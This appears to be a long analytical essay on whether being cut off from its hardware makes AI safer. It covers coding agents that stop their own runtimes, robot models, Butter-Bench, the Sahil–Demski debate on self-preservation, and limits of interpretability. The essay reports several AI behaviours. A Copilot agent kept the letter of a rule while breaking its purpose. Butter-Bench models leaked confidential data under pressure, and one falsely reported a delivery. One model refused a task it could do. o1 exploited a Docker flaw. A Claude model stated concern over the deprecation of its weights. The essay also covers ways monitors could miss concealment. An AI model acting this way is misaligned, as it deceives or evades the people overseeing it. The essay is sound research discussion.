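Commercial pressure supports the last part of the case, because faults that spoil answers annoy customers and give companies a reason to fix them quickly, as Anthropic did with its compiler fault. Sainburg and Weinreb are less confident than the engineers, but in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* they still call the split between model and runtime "neither a mistake nor a guarantee of robustness".

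### A chatbot that only writes text

If someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, even the worst reply it could produce is only text. The chip does almost the same work for each token, whichever one the model picks, and no choice of words can loosen a cable or change the model's weights. Ignoring the hardware therefore introduces almost no error here, apart from the rounding differences and chip faults that affect any program.

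Claude may well misidentify the chip it is running on. Anthropic runs the same weights on three makes of chip, so nothing learned in training can identify the one producing the current answer. Unless the prompt includes this information, any reply to "What chip are you running on?" is a guess. A wrong guess might waste a technician's afternoon, but it would not make Claude's other answers, such as a soup recipe, any worse.

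Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont who helped to develop robots made of living cells, says in Farsight's *Embodying Artificial Intelligence* that "without embodiment, AI is unsafe." He thinks an agent learns about cause and effect by pushing against the world and having the world push back, and that a sense of its own fragility would restrain its decisions. He expects chatbots to reach wrong conclusions because they have no "skin in the game".

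Bongard worries about the quality of what chatbots tell people. Bad advice can do harm, but it is unclear whether a fragile body would improve the advice. People have fragile bodies and still give confident, mistaken advice, especially when someone else will suffer the consequences. Beaulieu and Kriegman also answer the point about cause and effect by saying that a program could learn the same relations from records. The engineers' case is therefore very strong for this plain kind of chatbot. Its main limitation is that many products sold as chatbots can now also search the web, run code or open files.

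### Coding agents that stop their own runtime

A typical coding agent's model runs in a data centre, while its runtime runs on the programmer's computer. The computer's operating system treats the runtime like any other process, or running program. Any command that can stop a process can therefore stop the agent.

Programmers also routinely stop processes. When GitHub introduced Copilot CLI, a coding agent operated by typing in a terminal, GitHub's examples included having the agent find and stop whatever was using port 3000, a numbered channel that developers often use to test websites. The sample command included a setting that lets the agent use all its tools.

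An agent can accidentally stop its own runtime when the runtime matches the criteria it uses to choose which processes to stop. In one reported case, Copilot CLI was working on a Windows computer and had to stop an application before rebuilding it. The agent stopped every process called "node" or "dotnet" that had started in the past three hours, including its own runtime. The next two tool calls returned only a message that they had been interrupted, which looked like an unreliable tool. The agent worked out what had happened after the user typed "are you there". It had made the same mistake earlier in the session.

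The agent had instructions from the runtime to stop processes only by their individual ID numbers, never by name. Its command used ID numbers but collected them by searching for names, so it followed the rule's wording but not its purpose.

This accident resembles the anvil problem but has a different cause. Unlike AIXI, the coding agent could represent its situation well enough to explain the accident afterwards, but it did not use that knowledge when it wrote the command. The damage was also much smaller, because the weights in the data centre were unharmed and the user could carry on.

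Other products have had related problems:

- A user of Antigravity, Google's programming environment for agents, found that a command to stop everything called "node" crashed the whole environment, including the agent.
- *Background process termination crashes Claude Code in Docker containers* summarises a bug report about Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running in a container, which is a partly sealed-off environment on a computer. Stopping a background process there could stop Claude Code too, whether the user or the model had decided to do it. Starting each background process in a separate session prevented the crash, but Claude Code could then no longer monitor those processes.
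- In the editor Cursor, the agent could stop a program successfully and then wait for confirmation that was slow to arrive. The user zhaoxi2000, in *IDE bug. Agent is waiting sandbox response?*, described this in April 2026, and the reply called it "a known issue". The processes that the agent had stopped could delay the signal that its command had finished.

A runtime can also cause trouble without any decision by the model. In *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, a developer explains how Claude Code used up all the processes that a Mac allows. The runtime uses a standard utility called pgrep to track the programs it has started. This Mac had a second, faulty version of pgrep that listed every process on the computer instead of only the runtime's own. According to the developer, the runtime then ran the same check on each process listed, so 400 processes would lead to 400 more checks,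 and then to 160,000. Removing the faulty version appeared to solve the problem. As with the rewired heating controller, the program's instructions were unchanged, but a different interpreter gave them a different effect.

The evidence is anecdotal and consists of bug reports, forum posts and summaries of them. AI Productivity's *Claude Code Users Report AI Agents Running Unintended Destructive Commands* refers to "a growing number" of users whose agents crashed their own process, deleted files they needed or corrupted the project they were working on. People seldom report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from these accounts. But the accounts make it hard to say that current tools are entirely unaffected.

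The fixed-loop argument fails in these accidents because the model still receives and returns text, but its text can now change the program that feeds it. The rest of the engineers' case holds up fairly well, because a person was usually there to restart the agent and the remedies are ordinary programming. For example, before running a command that stops processes, the runtime could trace the chain of processes that started it and refuse if the command would stop any of them. It could also tell the model clearly when a command has killed its session.

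Each such remedy prevents only one kind of accident. A check on processes would not stop an agent from deleting its own settings file, filling the disk or cutting off the network connection to its model. More checks would make the agent safer, but its designers would have to think of each one. An agent might also interfere with the software around it on purpose, which is a separate problem.

### What an agent knows about where it runs

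A model gets some information about its own deployment from training, but training text is general and usually older than the product. It gets more from the prompt if the runtime's designers included it. A coding agent can also list the processes on a computer and find out which of them started the command it is running.

In the Copilot case, the agent could have found out that its runtime was on the list by running one more command, but nothing led it to check. A better model might check more often, and so might an agent trained on accidents of this kind. However, training alone would not put the facts about a particular computer into the weights.

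Researchers have more evidence about a different kind of self-knowledge, whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing in 2026 about the safety of robots and other AI that acts directly on the physical world, treat it as established that language models have this awareness. They expect robot models to acquire it too, because a simulated kitchen looks different from a real one. But a model can recognise a test from the style of the task. Identifying the process that keeps it running requires facts about one computer at one moment, so a model could do the first well and the second carelessly.

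### Why a robot with a large model may be only weakly embodied

Hoffmann and Patni argue that even robots, which seem least open to the charge of bodilessness, are subject to it because their designers treat the body as an accessory to a large model.

Hoffmann and Patni trace how language models spread through robot software between 2022 and 2024. In early systems such as SayCan, a language model only made the plan, and conventional software handled perception and movement. Later, image models turned camera pictures into descriptions, and language models wrote code for the robot to run. Designers then merged these parts into vision-language-action models such as RT-2, which take in images and an instruction and output movements. In all these systems, they say, the intelligent behaviour stays in the model, and the body merely connects the model's outputs to its next inputs.

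An older tradition in robotics relies much more on the body. Some machines can walk with no computer or motor, because the physics of their legs produces the gait. The facets of a house fly's eye are packed more densely towards the front. When the fly moves straight ahead, objects at its side sweep across its view faster than objects in front. The uneven spacing compensates for this, so the same simple circuit can detect motion across the whole eye. A large vision model trained on ordinary photographs can't make use of such an eye, because its input has to be a standard camera image.

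The clearest evidence for Hoffmann and Patni's view is how researchers train one model for many robots. Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between many institutions, combined 60 datasets from 22 types of robot, most of them arms. Its RT-X model receives recent images from a camera above the robot's shoulder and an instruction such as "pick up the orange fruit". It returns seven numbers: three for the position of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for how far it opens. Each number can take 256 values, so an arm with a range of one metre can be positioned in steps of about four millimetres.

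Those seven numbers mean much the same thing for every arm, which is why the robots can share data. They leave out the arm's joints and the forces between the gripper and what it holds. The models Hoffmann and Patni describe send 3 to 10 commands a second. If a glass slips from the gripper, it could fall about 5 centimetres before the next command at the fastest rate, and more than 50 at the slowest. Animals handle such events with faster circuits. Sainburg and Weinreb describe reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem that correct posture while slower parts of the brain deal with where the animal is going.

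Hoffmann and Patni think this limits what robots can learn from one another. The more a shared model represents about each body, the less of its knowledge carries over to other bodies. Hinton's digital copies can pool what they learn because they are all the same network, but robots can do so only as far as designers make them alike or hide their differences.

Another difficulty is that the model usually learns from recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. Hoffmann and Patni compare this with a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein on kittens raised in the dark. One kitten walked, and its movements carried a second kitten past the same sights on a trolley. Later, only the kittens that had walked placed their paws correctly and avoided an apparent drop. Hoffmann and Patni admit that the comparison is imperfect, because a robot's recording can include the motor commands,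 which the passive kitten never had. But the model still cannot try an action of its own and see what happens.

Hoffmann and Patni call treating the robot's body as something to standardise or hide a form of "Cartesian dualism" that "will in the end hinder progress". They want engineers to design the controller and the body together, and to let robots learn by acting.

Some newer results count against Hoffmann and Patni. Alt and colleagues describe π0.5, a model that can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. They report that 97.6 per cent of its training examples came from sources such as other robots, web images and hand-written labels, so knowledge seems to transfer between bodies better than Hoffmann and Patni feared. The model also has a separate component that generates movements directly instead of choosing them from a fixed set of word-like steps. But Alt and colleagues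 also report that models trained on large, varied collections of robot data still fail at unfamiliar manipulation tasks and are less reliable with new objects and in new surroundings.

Sainburg and Weinreb count models that go straight from images to movement among the more integrated AI systems, while Hoffmann and Patni call them weakly embodied. Both descriptions can be right, because more of the control has moved into the network, but the network may still represent very little about the body it controls. Controlling an arm also gives the model no information about its own processor. RT-X's inputs are camera images and words, so someone would have to tell it that its computer was overheating.

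### A robot that had to pass the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, 2025) tested how well general-purpose language models could direct a simple robot in a real office. The robot was small and wheeled, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. Its own software handled obstacles and short-range steering. The language model received photographs and a map, and chose actions such as driving forward, going to a point on the map, returning to the charger or sending someone a message.

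The robot had five separate tasks and a sixth that combined them. It had to find some delivered packages, work out which bag held the butter, notice that the person who wanted it had left their desk, wait until they had taken it, and plan a long route in stages of at most four metres. Each model tried every task five times. For comparison, three people used a web page to steer the robot with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the office layout in advance. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

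| Task | People | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Identify butter | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Notice absence | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for pick-up | 67 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan route | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
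| Whole task | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 95 | 37 | 40 | 27 | 30 | 23 | 7 |

The gap between people and models is large, but the ranking of the leading models means little, since Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11 of 30. Sharrock and colleagues also attribute Claude's 60 per cent success rate on route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and repeated failures sometimes let the robot drift round the corner.

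Many of the failures had nothing to do with the body. Grok 4, for example, sent a message that it had delivered the butter, then left for the charger six seconds later. That was too soon for anyone to have picked the butter up, and a person might make the same mistake by email.

Sharrock and colleagues also concluded that training a model specifically for robotics had not helped, because Google's robotics model, Gemini ER 1.5, scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence because Google did not specify which version of Gemini 2.5 it had started from, and the robotics model's speed was closer to that of the smaller Flash version. If Google started from Flash, the comparison was partly between a small model and a large one.

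The incidents outside the scored tasks are more relevant to embodiment. The model tried to drive down stairs until the researchers added a sentence to the prompt telling it that it was controlling a wheeled robot, but nobody could write a sentence for every physical limit of a more complicated machine. Knowing the limit was not always enough. The model once tried to warn people about some stairs, moved closer to photograph them, and drove off the edge because it controlled its small movements badly. Llama 4 Maverick made the opposite mistake and refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, although its prompt explained that people could put things on its tray.

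During early development, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was in control when the robot's battery ran low and the charging dock was broken. It produced pages of theatrical text about an emergency, including a musical about docking. The researchers could not get newer models to do this. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. This supports the claim that failures tend to disappear as models improve.

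The researchers then tried to use a low battery to pressure the models. They led the models to believe the charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for confidential information on an unattended laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share the text but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers did not make the same requests of a fully charged robot, so it is impossible to tell whether the low battery made any difference.

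A flat battery would not have stopped the language model. The robot's onboard computer was a Raspberry Pi, far too small to run models of this size, so the model ran elsewhere. Butter-Bench tested only the model's knowledge of the robot it was supposed to look after, not of the hardware the model ran on.

All the models in the table date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the best current models would do. The incidents are more useful as examples of the kinds of mistake to test for.

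### Open problems in physical AI safety

The usual precautions with a coding agent are to try the work on a copy, keep a backup and stop the program if something looks wrong. These are much less dependable with robots. A simulated kitchen only approximates a real one, a backup cannot repair a broken wrist, and stopping may be dangerous. A drone that switches off in flight falls, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil remains a hazard.

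Specifying what a robot should avoid is also hard. Alt and colleagues give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. It could do this with gentle, accurate movements and without breaking a safety standard that limits the force of collisions. Self-driving cars offer only partial guidance, because their safety depends largely on not touching things, while a household robot has to touch things to be useful. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the scene, and Alt and colleagues cite evidence that models can identify a risk in the abstract but fail to act on it in a particular situation.

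Methods developed for text may not carry over to robots. Researchers have shown that words on a poster or bag can act as instructions to a robot that sees them, and the attack worked in different light and from different angles. Alt and colleagues add that safety training done in text transfers poorly to images. Robots are also harder to monitor, because a monitor can't read a stream of motor commands the way it reads a written plan, and it has very little time to react. Making a model reason about safety before it acts can help, but it made models considerably less capable on IS-Bench, a test of safe behaviour in household tasks.

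As robots spread, people take longer to repair them. A company can replace a faulty chatbot on its own servers, but correcting a fleet of robots may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would speed this up, but it would reduce privacy to some extent and an attacker might use it. If every robot runs the same weights, an unusual situation that causes one to make a mistake may cause the others to make it too.

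Alt and colleagues also suggest that a robot could tamper with its own body. An engineer can put a coding agent's safeguards on a different computer, but a robot with capable hands may be able to reach its own emergency stop, force limiter or sensors. They present this as a risk of advanced systems and cite no case of it happening. Their post also launches Convergent Robotics, a laboratory that will work on these problems, so it is partly an argument for their own field. The post is a good list of what engineers do not yet know how to do, but it contains little information about how often the failures will occur.

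### When the argument stops holding

The engineers' case is sound where a system's output cannot damage what keeps it running, or where something outside the system will survive the damage and can undo it. A coding agent on a temporary virtual machine meets the second condition. If it deletes every file it depends on, its owner will lose only an hour's work. But if the same agent works overnight on a computer that also holds its backups and the only program that would alert its owner to a problem, one careless command could delete all three.

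Somebody also has to notice the failure in time. The Copilot agent detected its mistake because a user was waiting for an answer, and customers complained about Claude's odd output before Anthropic had found the cause. An agent that works unattended for a day has no such user. Its developers can use an automatic monitor instead, provided the monitor does not depend on the same process, disk or power supply as the agent.

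A model's successors can learn from a crash only if the log survives and records the cause. In the Copilot case, the log recorded only that something had interrupted a tool. With robots, some accidents would also do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn, however good the records are.

None of these conditions depends on how intelligent the model is. A more capable model would probably make fewer careless mistakes, but people would trust it with longer tasks and wider permissions. An agent that makes a tenth as many dangerous errors per command but runs a hundred times as many commands without supervision will make ten times as many dangerous errors.

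## Does being cut off from its hardware make an AI safer or more dangerous?

Sahil thinks AI will stay bad at looking after itself for some time, because software that can run on any machine has little connection to the machine it is running on. A coding agent that stops its own runtime shows this weakness. People who fear that AI will escape human control usually imagine the opposite, a system that protects itself so well that nobody can switch it off. Demski presents and questions Sahil's argument in two essays.

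### A bedroom with two temperatures

In *Questioning Computationalism*, Demski explains the argument through a thought experiment. Someone is lying in bed, adjusting the blankets, the window and the heating to stay comfortable. Without their knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans them and their surroundings down to the molecules and runs a perfect simulation on a computer. The simulated person feels too warm and opens the simulated window. Meanwhile, the alien computer is heating up, and if it overheats, the simulation will stop.

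Opening the window cools the simulated bedroom but not the computer. Before the copying, the person's thoughts about temperature were about something that could kill them. The copy has the same thoughts, but they are now about the simulated room, and it has none about the computer's temperature. Demski makes the same point about injury in *What, if not agency?*, where the copy's pain and healing respond to its virtual organs. Sahil concludes that thoughts about one's own body do not carry over when a computation moves to a new machine, even if the computation is unchanged.

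Some readers of Demski's essays were unconvinced. One pointed out that a perfect simulation would include simulated cells, so the copy would die if the simulated bedroom became cold enough. Its drive to survive would still work. This is true, but the copy would also depend on the temperature of the computer running it, which it would not know about.

The thought experiment shows less than it first seems to, because ignorance can endanger anyone, including people with living bodies. A family asleep in a house filling with carbon monoxide, which has no smell, cannot protect itself, but a cheap alarm solves that problem. Sahil needs to show that the copy's problem is harder to solve.

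Demski finds a similar difficulty in an older thought experiment, in which engineers replace a person's neurons one at a time with tiny computers that behave in the same way, usually said to happen without the person noticing. Suppose the person later falls ill, and doctors who don't know about the replacements put them in an MRI scanner, whose powerful magnet could damage the computers. The person can't protect the computers without knowing about them, but knowing would make the person behave differently from the original, so the copy would no longer be perfect. Demski accepts that this is a technical flaw in some arguments for treating the mind as a computation.

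### What Sahil predicts

Sahil predicts that AI will not automatically get better at protecting itself as it improves at other things, though he does not claim that it can never learn to. AI may become very good at programming and mathematics while remaining poor at protecting itself, gaining power or carrying out a planned betrayal of its operators. Dangers from AI acting on its own would then arrive later than its other abilities. Demski notes that the delay could last months, years or decades.

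Sahil accepts that models already show some resistance to being switched off, and the prediction allows for this. He expects an AI that is superintelligent in other ways to manage only "a caricature of self-defense", like a person who knows they should see a doctor but never makes the appointment.

Sahil also argues that some alarming behaviour is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted. His example is o1, an OpenAI model that exploited a weakness in Docker, a program that runs other software in partly sealed-off environments. The model was taking part in a challenge that was explicitly about exploiting weaknesses. Sahil calls the hack impressive but thinks the prompt may have cued it, in which case it would be no evidence of a drive towards independence. He adds that if a person has to trigger such behaviour, people may have more chances to pause or shut down the system. His criticism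 of that test is fair, though a model that can hack on request could still do a lot of damage.

Much depends on whether the prediction is right. Sahil hopes people will use the delay to have AI turn vague ideas about safety, such as "deception" and "power", into something they can work with. Demski points out that this plan assumes the AI is not secretly getting those ideas wrong on purpose.

### Is it enough to tell the copy?

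Demski's main reply is that someone could simply tell the copy where it is. Its concept of temperature would then split in two, because it would want the bedroom at 20 degrees for comfort and the computer cool enough to keep running. Sahil agrees that this could happen eventually but expects it to be much harder than Demski thinks.

One reader argued that people already do what Sahil expects to be difficult. Some wonder whether they are living in a simulation, and think about how to be interesting or helpful to whoever might be running it. This shows that a mind can think about a machine it has never seen. It is weaker evidence that the mind would look after that machine well, since these people cannot check whether their efforts make any difference.

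Sahil answers that knowing something is different from caring about it. In a recorded debate described on Groundless, his research group's website, he and Demski imagine phoning a person inside a simulation to tell them the truth. Sahil argues that the message may have little effect because the person is absorbed in the world they already live in, not because they are stupid. Demski was still unconvinced at the end.

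Everyday life gives some support to Sahil. Many smokers know what smoking does to their lungs and carry on. But many people also leave a building when the fire alarm sounds, even if they can't see or smell smoke. Whether information changes behaviour seems to depend on how urgent the danger is and how easy it is to act. An overheating computer could be more like a fire than like smoking in both respects.

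Sahil compares an AI cut off from its hardware to people born unable to feel pain. He says these people die younger because they lack the motivation to take care of themselves, even though they know they should. Demski is unsure about this explanation and cites a Wikipedia article suggesting that they come to harm because they do not notice infections and injuries. If the problem is a lack of information, an AI may need only a thermometer to monitor its hardware, but telling it about its hardware might achieve little if the problem is a lack of motivation.

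The comparison between a copied person and a language model is also imperfect. The copied person already wants to live and only has to learn that survival now depends on the alien computer. A language model may not want to live. It was trained on a great deal of text about people who do, and it can imitate them, but neither Sahil nor Demski shows how much imitating them makes the model want to live too. Telling a model about its chips may therefore have less effect than telling the copied person about the computer.

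### Training an AI to look after its chips

Demski also replies that developers could train an AI to protect its hardware by rewarding it for doing so, even if it did not already want to survive. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job and loses 1 point for every degree its processor runs above 80 degrees. If it works at full speed and the processor reaches 95 degrees, it scores 10 − 15 = −5. If it works more slowly and the processor reaches 82 degrees, it scores 10 − 2 = 8. Training would favour the slower method, even though nobody explained to the agent why heat matters.

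Sahil objects that a sensor can give a machine information but cannot make it care. Demski answers that rewards, unlike observations, shape what an agent tries to achieve, so a reward tied to temperature is a way of making it care. The agent might wirehead by tampering with the thermometer, but Demski points out that living things have the same weakness.

Sahil and Demski disagree more generally about how easily a mind can take on new concerns. Sahil compares the task to giving a person a new sense, or to making them fall in love, which nobody can do by force. He thinks that simply installing an ability, as when a film character downloads kung fu, would produce strange seizures instead of skilled movement. Demski replies that people rarely need new senses, because they build instruments that turn unfamiliar signals into familiar ones, as a microscope does when it makes very small things visible.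 By the same reasoning, a language model would not need a new sense to detect heat, because a program could write "processor: 95 degrees" in its prompt.

Demski has the stronger argument about safety. An agent that reliably keeps its processor cool is protecting itself, whether or not it cares in Sahil's sense. Any protection people get from an AI's neglect of its hardware could therefore disappear if a developer rewarded the AI for saving on repairs.

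Because developers can copy a digital model, as Hinton emphasises, it can survive the loss of any one processor. Its future depends more on its stored weights and on whether a company keeps running them, so the temperature of a chip may also be the wrong thing to look at. Models can read about their weights and the company's decisions in ordinary text. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post, says that Mythos, one of Anthropic's Claude models, rated the deprecation of its weights as its top concern in welfare assessments, 55 percentage points above any earlier Claude model. As the post acknowledges, the answer may only repeat training data about what an AI should want. A stated concern also does not show how well the model would protect its weights if it tried.

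### What would count as evidence

One reader asked Demski what could convince Sahil that a language model was defending itself. The reader did not expect Sahil to be persuaded by "#keep4o", a campaign by users who wanted OpenAI to keep its GPT-4o model available, and suspected that Sahil would go on crediting the humans who helped the AI until no humans were left. Demski similarly worries that someone could say AI depended on people until it had replaced the whole global economy, which complete independence would require.

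Demski nevertheless thinks the view could yield testable predictions about Vending-Bench 2, which measures how well a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. He does not say what score would count against Sahil's view. A poor score would also be hard to interpret, because a model can run a business badly for reasons unrelated to its hardware.

A more direct test would compare how well an agent maintains its own machine with how well it maintains someone else's. Researchers could give the agent two servers with the same fault, one of which runs the agent itself. If it repaired both equally well, or did so once the prompt identified its own server, that would support Demski's view. If it could correctly explain that it needed its own server but still neglected it, and kept doing so as its other abilities improved, that would support Sahil's.

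Researchers would have to rule out other explanations for such neglect. One reader of *What, if not agency?* suggests that language models accept shutdown because they mostly pursue short-term goals. An agent has to keep running to finish a year-long project, but it has little reason to care about next month if its work will be done in five minutes. If so, agents should get better at protecting themselves as their tasks get longer, even if nobody gives them information about their hardware. Developers might also have trained a model to accept shutdown, which would make it look unable to protect itself.

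Sahil's partial answer to the point about long projects is that things people value only as a means to something else tend to decay through neglect. Demski thinks how strongly people care matters more than why. For example, a delivery driver who has no love for the van may still check the brakes every morning if the job depends on it.

### Dennett and the neurons that work for their food

Sahil's argument is part of a wider dispute about whether computers lack something that living things have. Demski was struck that the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who spent most of his career defending the view that minds are a kind of computation, became more sympathetic late in life to the view that computers do lack something.

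Dennett was reviewing *Incomplete Nature*, a book by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. According to a journal review of the book, Deacon thinks science leaves out feeling, value and purpose. He proposes to include them by treating absence as real, much as mathematicians gained a useful number when they adopted zero. *Romantic Science (or, something missing is missing)* (2014), a blog post about Dennett's review, reports that Dennett divided thinkers into "Enlightenment" and "Romantic" camps. He said that Deacon's book had moved him in the Romantic direction and had him "re-examining fundamental working assumptions".

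Demski found a clearer account in a talk Dennett gave the same year as the review. Dennett compared a computer chip to a communist economy, because every transistor gets power regardless of how useful it has been. He compared the brain to a capitalist economy, because neurons have to work for their energy. He suggested that this competition for energy might be essential to intelligence.

Demski was baffled at first, since programmers can simulate competition. For decades, for example, genetic algorithms have generated many candidate solutions to a problem, discarded the worst and bred new ones from the rest. He also doubts that idle neurons starve. Dennett had expressed a similar idea in a 2008 essay, before Deacon's book came out, so Deacon may not have been the one who changed Dennett's mind about this.

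Dennett's suggestion has held up poorly as a claim about what AI can do, since language models now perform a very wide range of intellectual work on chips that power every transistor alike. It may hold up better as a claim about motivation. A cell that fails to get energy dies, so evolution has had billions of years to make cells seek it, while nothing comparable has happened to the parts of a chip.

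### Jaeger's case that algorithms are not agents

Jaeger draws a much stronger conclusion than Sahil from the difference between machines and living things. He thinks that a program running on a digital computer is not an agent at all, and that AI is so unlikely to escape human control that people should concentrate on the harm it does now.

Jaeger begins with how a cell stays alive. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats. The fats form a membrane, and some of the proteins become pumps that control what passes through it, keeping the inside of the cell in the condition the metabolism needs. These processes depend on each other, and together they continually produce the cell's own parts. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. He argues that autopoiesis gives the cell a goal of its own, to keep going, and that this goal is the root of all natural agency.

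A program does no work to stay in existence, so it has no such goal. People can store it, erase it and load it again years later, and it will still run as well. Its goals come from whoever wrote or trained it. Jaeger accepts that a computer could simulate self-manufacture, but thinks the simulation would be incomplete. To have a body in his sense, a program would have to produce its own hardware for its own purposes, which would require new kinds of computer and much more flexible materials.

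Jaeger therefore wants existing AI to be regulated. He is particularly concerned about programs that pass for people, and quotes Dennett's remark that "counterfeit people" are at least as serious a problem as counterfeit money. He wants developers to make algorithms easy to tell apart from real agents.

Jaeger's account of how living things differ from programs is persuasive, but his conclusion about risk also depends on assuming that only something with goals of its own could become dangerous without human direction. A heat-seeking missile, which Demski's essay mentions for another purpose, is a good counterexample. Engineers gave the missile its goal, it does nothing to preserve itself, and it is destroyed if it succeeds, but it can still hit the wrong aircraft. An AI agent whose developers chose its goal badly could likewise cause harm that nobody intended, even if Jaeger is right that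 it is not an agent in the biological sense.

Jaeger also expects algorithms to depend on people to act on the world, which is much less true now that agents can run commands, move files and use websites. He holds that algorithms cannot deal with ambiguous problems, but coding agents often receive vague requests and have to work out what the problem is, although they sometimes get it wrong. Bennett's conclusion that AI will be safer because it is more limited has a similar gap.

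### An AI that breaks itself first

An older suggestion, from online discussions of AIXI, is that an AI might be safer if it cannot recognise its own hardware. Suppose such an AI is seeking more computing power and finds a powerful computer within easy reach. It starts to reprogram the computer, not recognising it as the one it runs on, and destroys itself. One participant compared this to a fuse, which melts before a dangerous current can do more damage. The same participant thought developers could ask such an AI to design its successor, switch it off without resistance, and check the design before building the successor.

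The idea that an AI might limit the harm it does by accidentally shutting itself down fits AIXI better than a language model, which can know that it runs on a computer. Coding agents sometimes stop their own runtimes, but this offers little protection because the user can restart the agent. Developers also have good reason to prevent these accidents, and preventing them would remove even that protection.

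Even if an AI that tried to seize more computing power would usually disable itself by mistake first, this would not be enough protection with many copies. If 1,000 copies tried and 90 per cent disabled themselves, about 100 would get through, by luck or by understanding their situation better. An AI could also cause harm before it broke down, for example by wiping a disk that held a company's records as well as its own program.

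### Which dangers would remain

If Sahil is right, the main benefit is that people could switch off a misbehaving AI without it resisting. That would be valuable during testing, because developers could correct their mistakes. But it would help only if someone noticed the problem in time and wanted to stop it.

Someone who misuses AI does not want to stop it. A criminal who uses an agent to attack a hospital's computers would gain nothing if the agent strongly wanted to survive, and might prefer one that carried on when the attack was certain to get it deleted. Sahil and Demski count misuse among what they call "indifference risks", in which a person or machine with power over others is not moved by their needs. They hope that people will use AI to build software for their own needs, but one reader worried that large amounts of custom software would make misuse easier and harder to trace.

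An AI would also remain indifferent to people, as Sahil's own reasoning suggests. He thinks it is difficult to make an AI care about anything it has only been told about, whether that is human welfare or the temperature of a chip. Demski notes that, on this view, the same difficulty makes AI less able to protect itself and harder to align with human values. If developers overcame this difficulty, they could use the method to make AI care about people, its own survival, or both.

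Careless damage could become more common if an agent pays no attention to the computer it runs on, because it may also overlook the other programs there. If it fills the disk with temporary files, it may crash both itself and a clinic's appointment system running on the same computer. An agent that checked the disk to protect itself would also have protected the clinic, so a little concern for its own hardware could make it safer to work with.

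An AI does not have to be good at self-preservation in any absolute sense to be hard to control. One reader observed that people are not very rational about avoiding death either, since few of them demand more research into ageing. A dangerous AI would only have to protect itself better than its opponents could attack it.

An AI might not have to protect itself, because people may do it. A company that earns money from a model keeps backups of its weights, guards the data centre and repairs the cooling. Users who grow attached to a model may campaign against its retirement, as they did for GPT-4o. An AI could therefore be difficult to switch off even if it had no interest in its own survival.

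## Would safety methods survive a change in what the model runs on?

To tell whether an AI is safe, researchers test what it does and also look inside it. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal numbers produce its behaviour. In a 2025 research programme, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), Matthew Farr and colleagues argue that interpretability relies too much on the layers beneath those numbers staying the same.

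### Why a weight means nothing by itself

A weight such as 0.3 is useful only inside an architecture, which determines what signal it multiplies and where the product goes. The same weight might help a model recognise a question in one position and translate a French verb in another. Even the weight's value depends on a lower layer, the number format used to read its bits. The sixteen bits 0011111010011010 represent about 0.30 in bfloat16 and about 1.65 in FP16, another common 16-bit format.

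Interpretability researchers mostly study a network's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They take the architecture as given, and people who design architectures largely take the operating system and the chips as given. This works well as long as the lower levels change more slowly than the ones above them.

Farr and colleagues describe the layers with a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. For example, a cash register's task is to add up prices. It represents them as decimal digits, and its gears carry out the steps. Another register could add the same prices in binary, or with electronics instead of gears. Farr and colleagues count both the digits and the gears as substrate. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, and the substrate includes the network's architecture as well as the chips.

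### Two bets on a network's structure

According to Farr and colleagues, interpretability research relies on two assumptions. The first is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough, as they become more capable, for current techniques to keep working. The second is that researchers will be able to tell reliably from this structure whether a system is safe. If both assumptions hold, researchers can find the structures that cause bad behaviour and remove them, block them or design networks that never develop them.

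Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations that appears whenever a model is about to conceal a mistake, and they build an alarm that detects it. The alarm relies on the pattern being stable across models and continuing to predict concealment. It won't work if the next model has a different architecture with no matching pattern to detect, and it will miss some cases if the pattern remains but the model also conceals mistakes without it.

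Researchers can misunderstand a network by ignoring parts they treat as background, even when what it runs on hasn't changed. They commonly disable a component to find out what it does, but later layers often make up for the loss. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed roughly 30 per cent of this compensation in a small model, Pythia-160M, to a step that only rescales the numbers between layers. Someone who ignored that step could conclude that an important component hardly mattered.

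### Four ways the layers could change

The mildest of the four scenarios in *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* keeps the model the same but gives it external tools. Suppose an alarm can detect planning inside a model that schedules deliveries. If the developers give the model a file for notes and it starts planning there, less of the planning happens inside the network, so the alarm may miss it. The change could also make supervision easier, since a person can read notes but not a list of activations. This only helps if someone reads the file and the notes reflect what the model is doing.

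Adding a second model can have a similar effect. Farr and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that had poorer safeguards. Together the models produced insecure code, although neither's safeguards had failed. Testing each model separately would have missed the problem.

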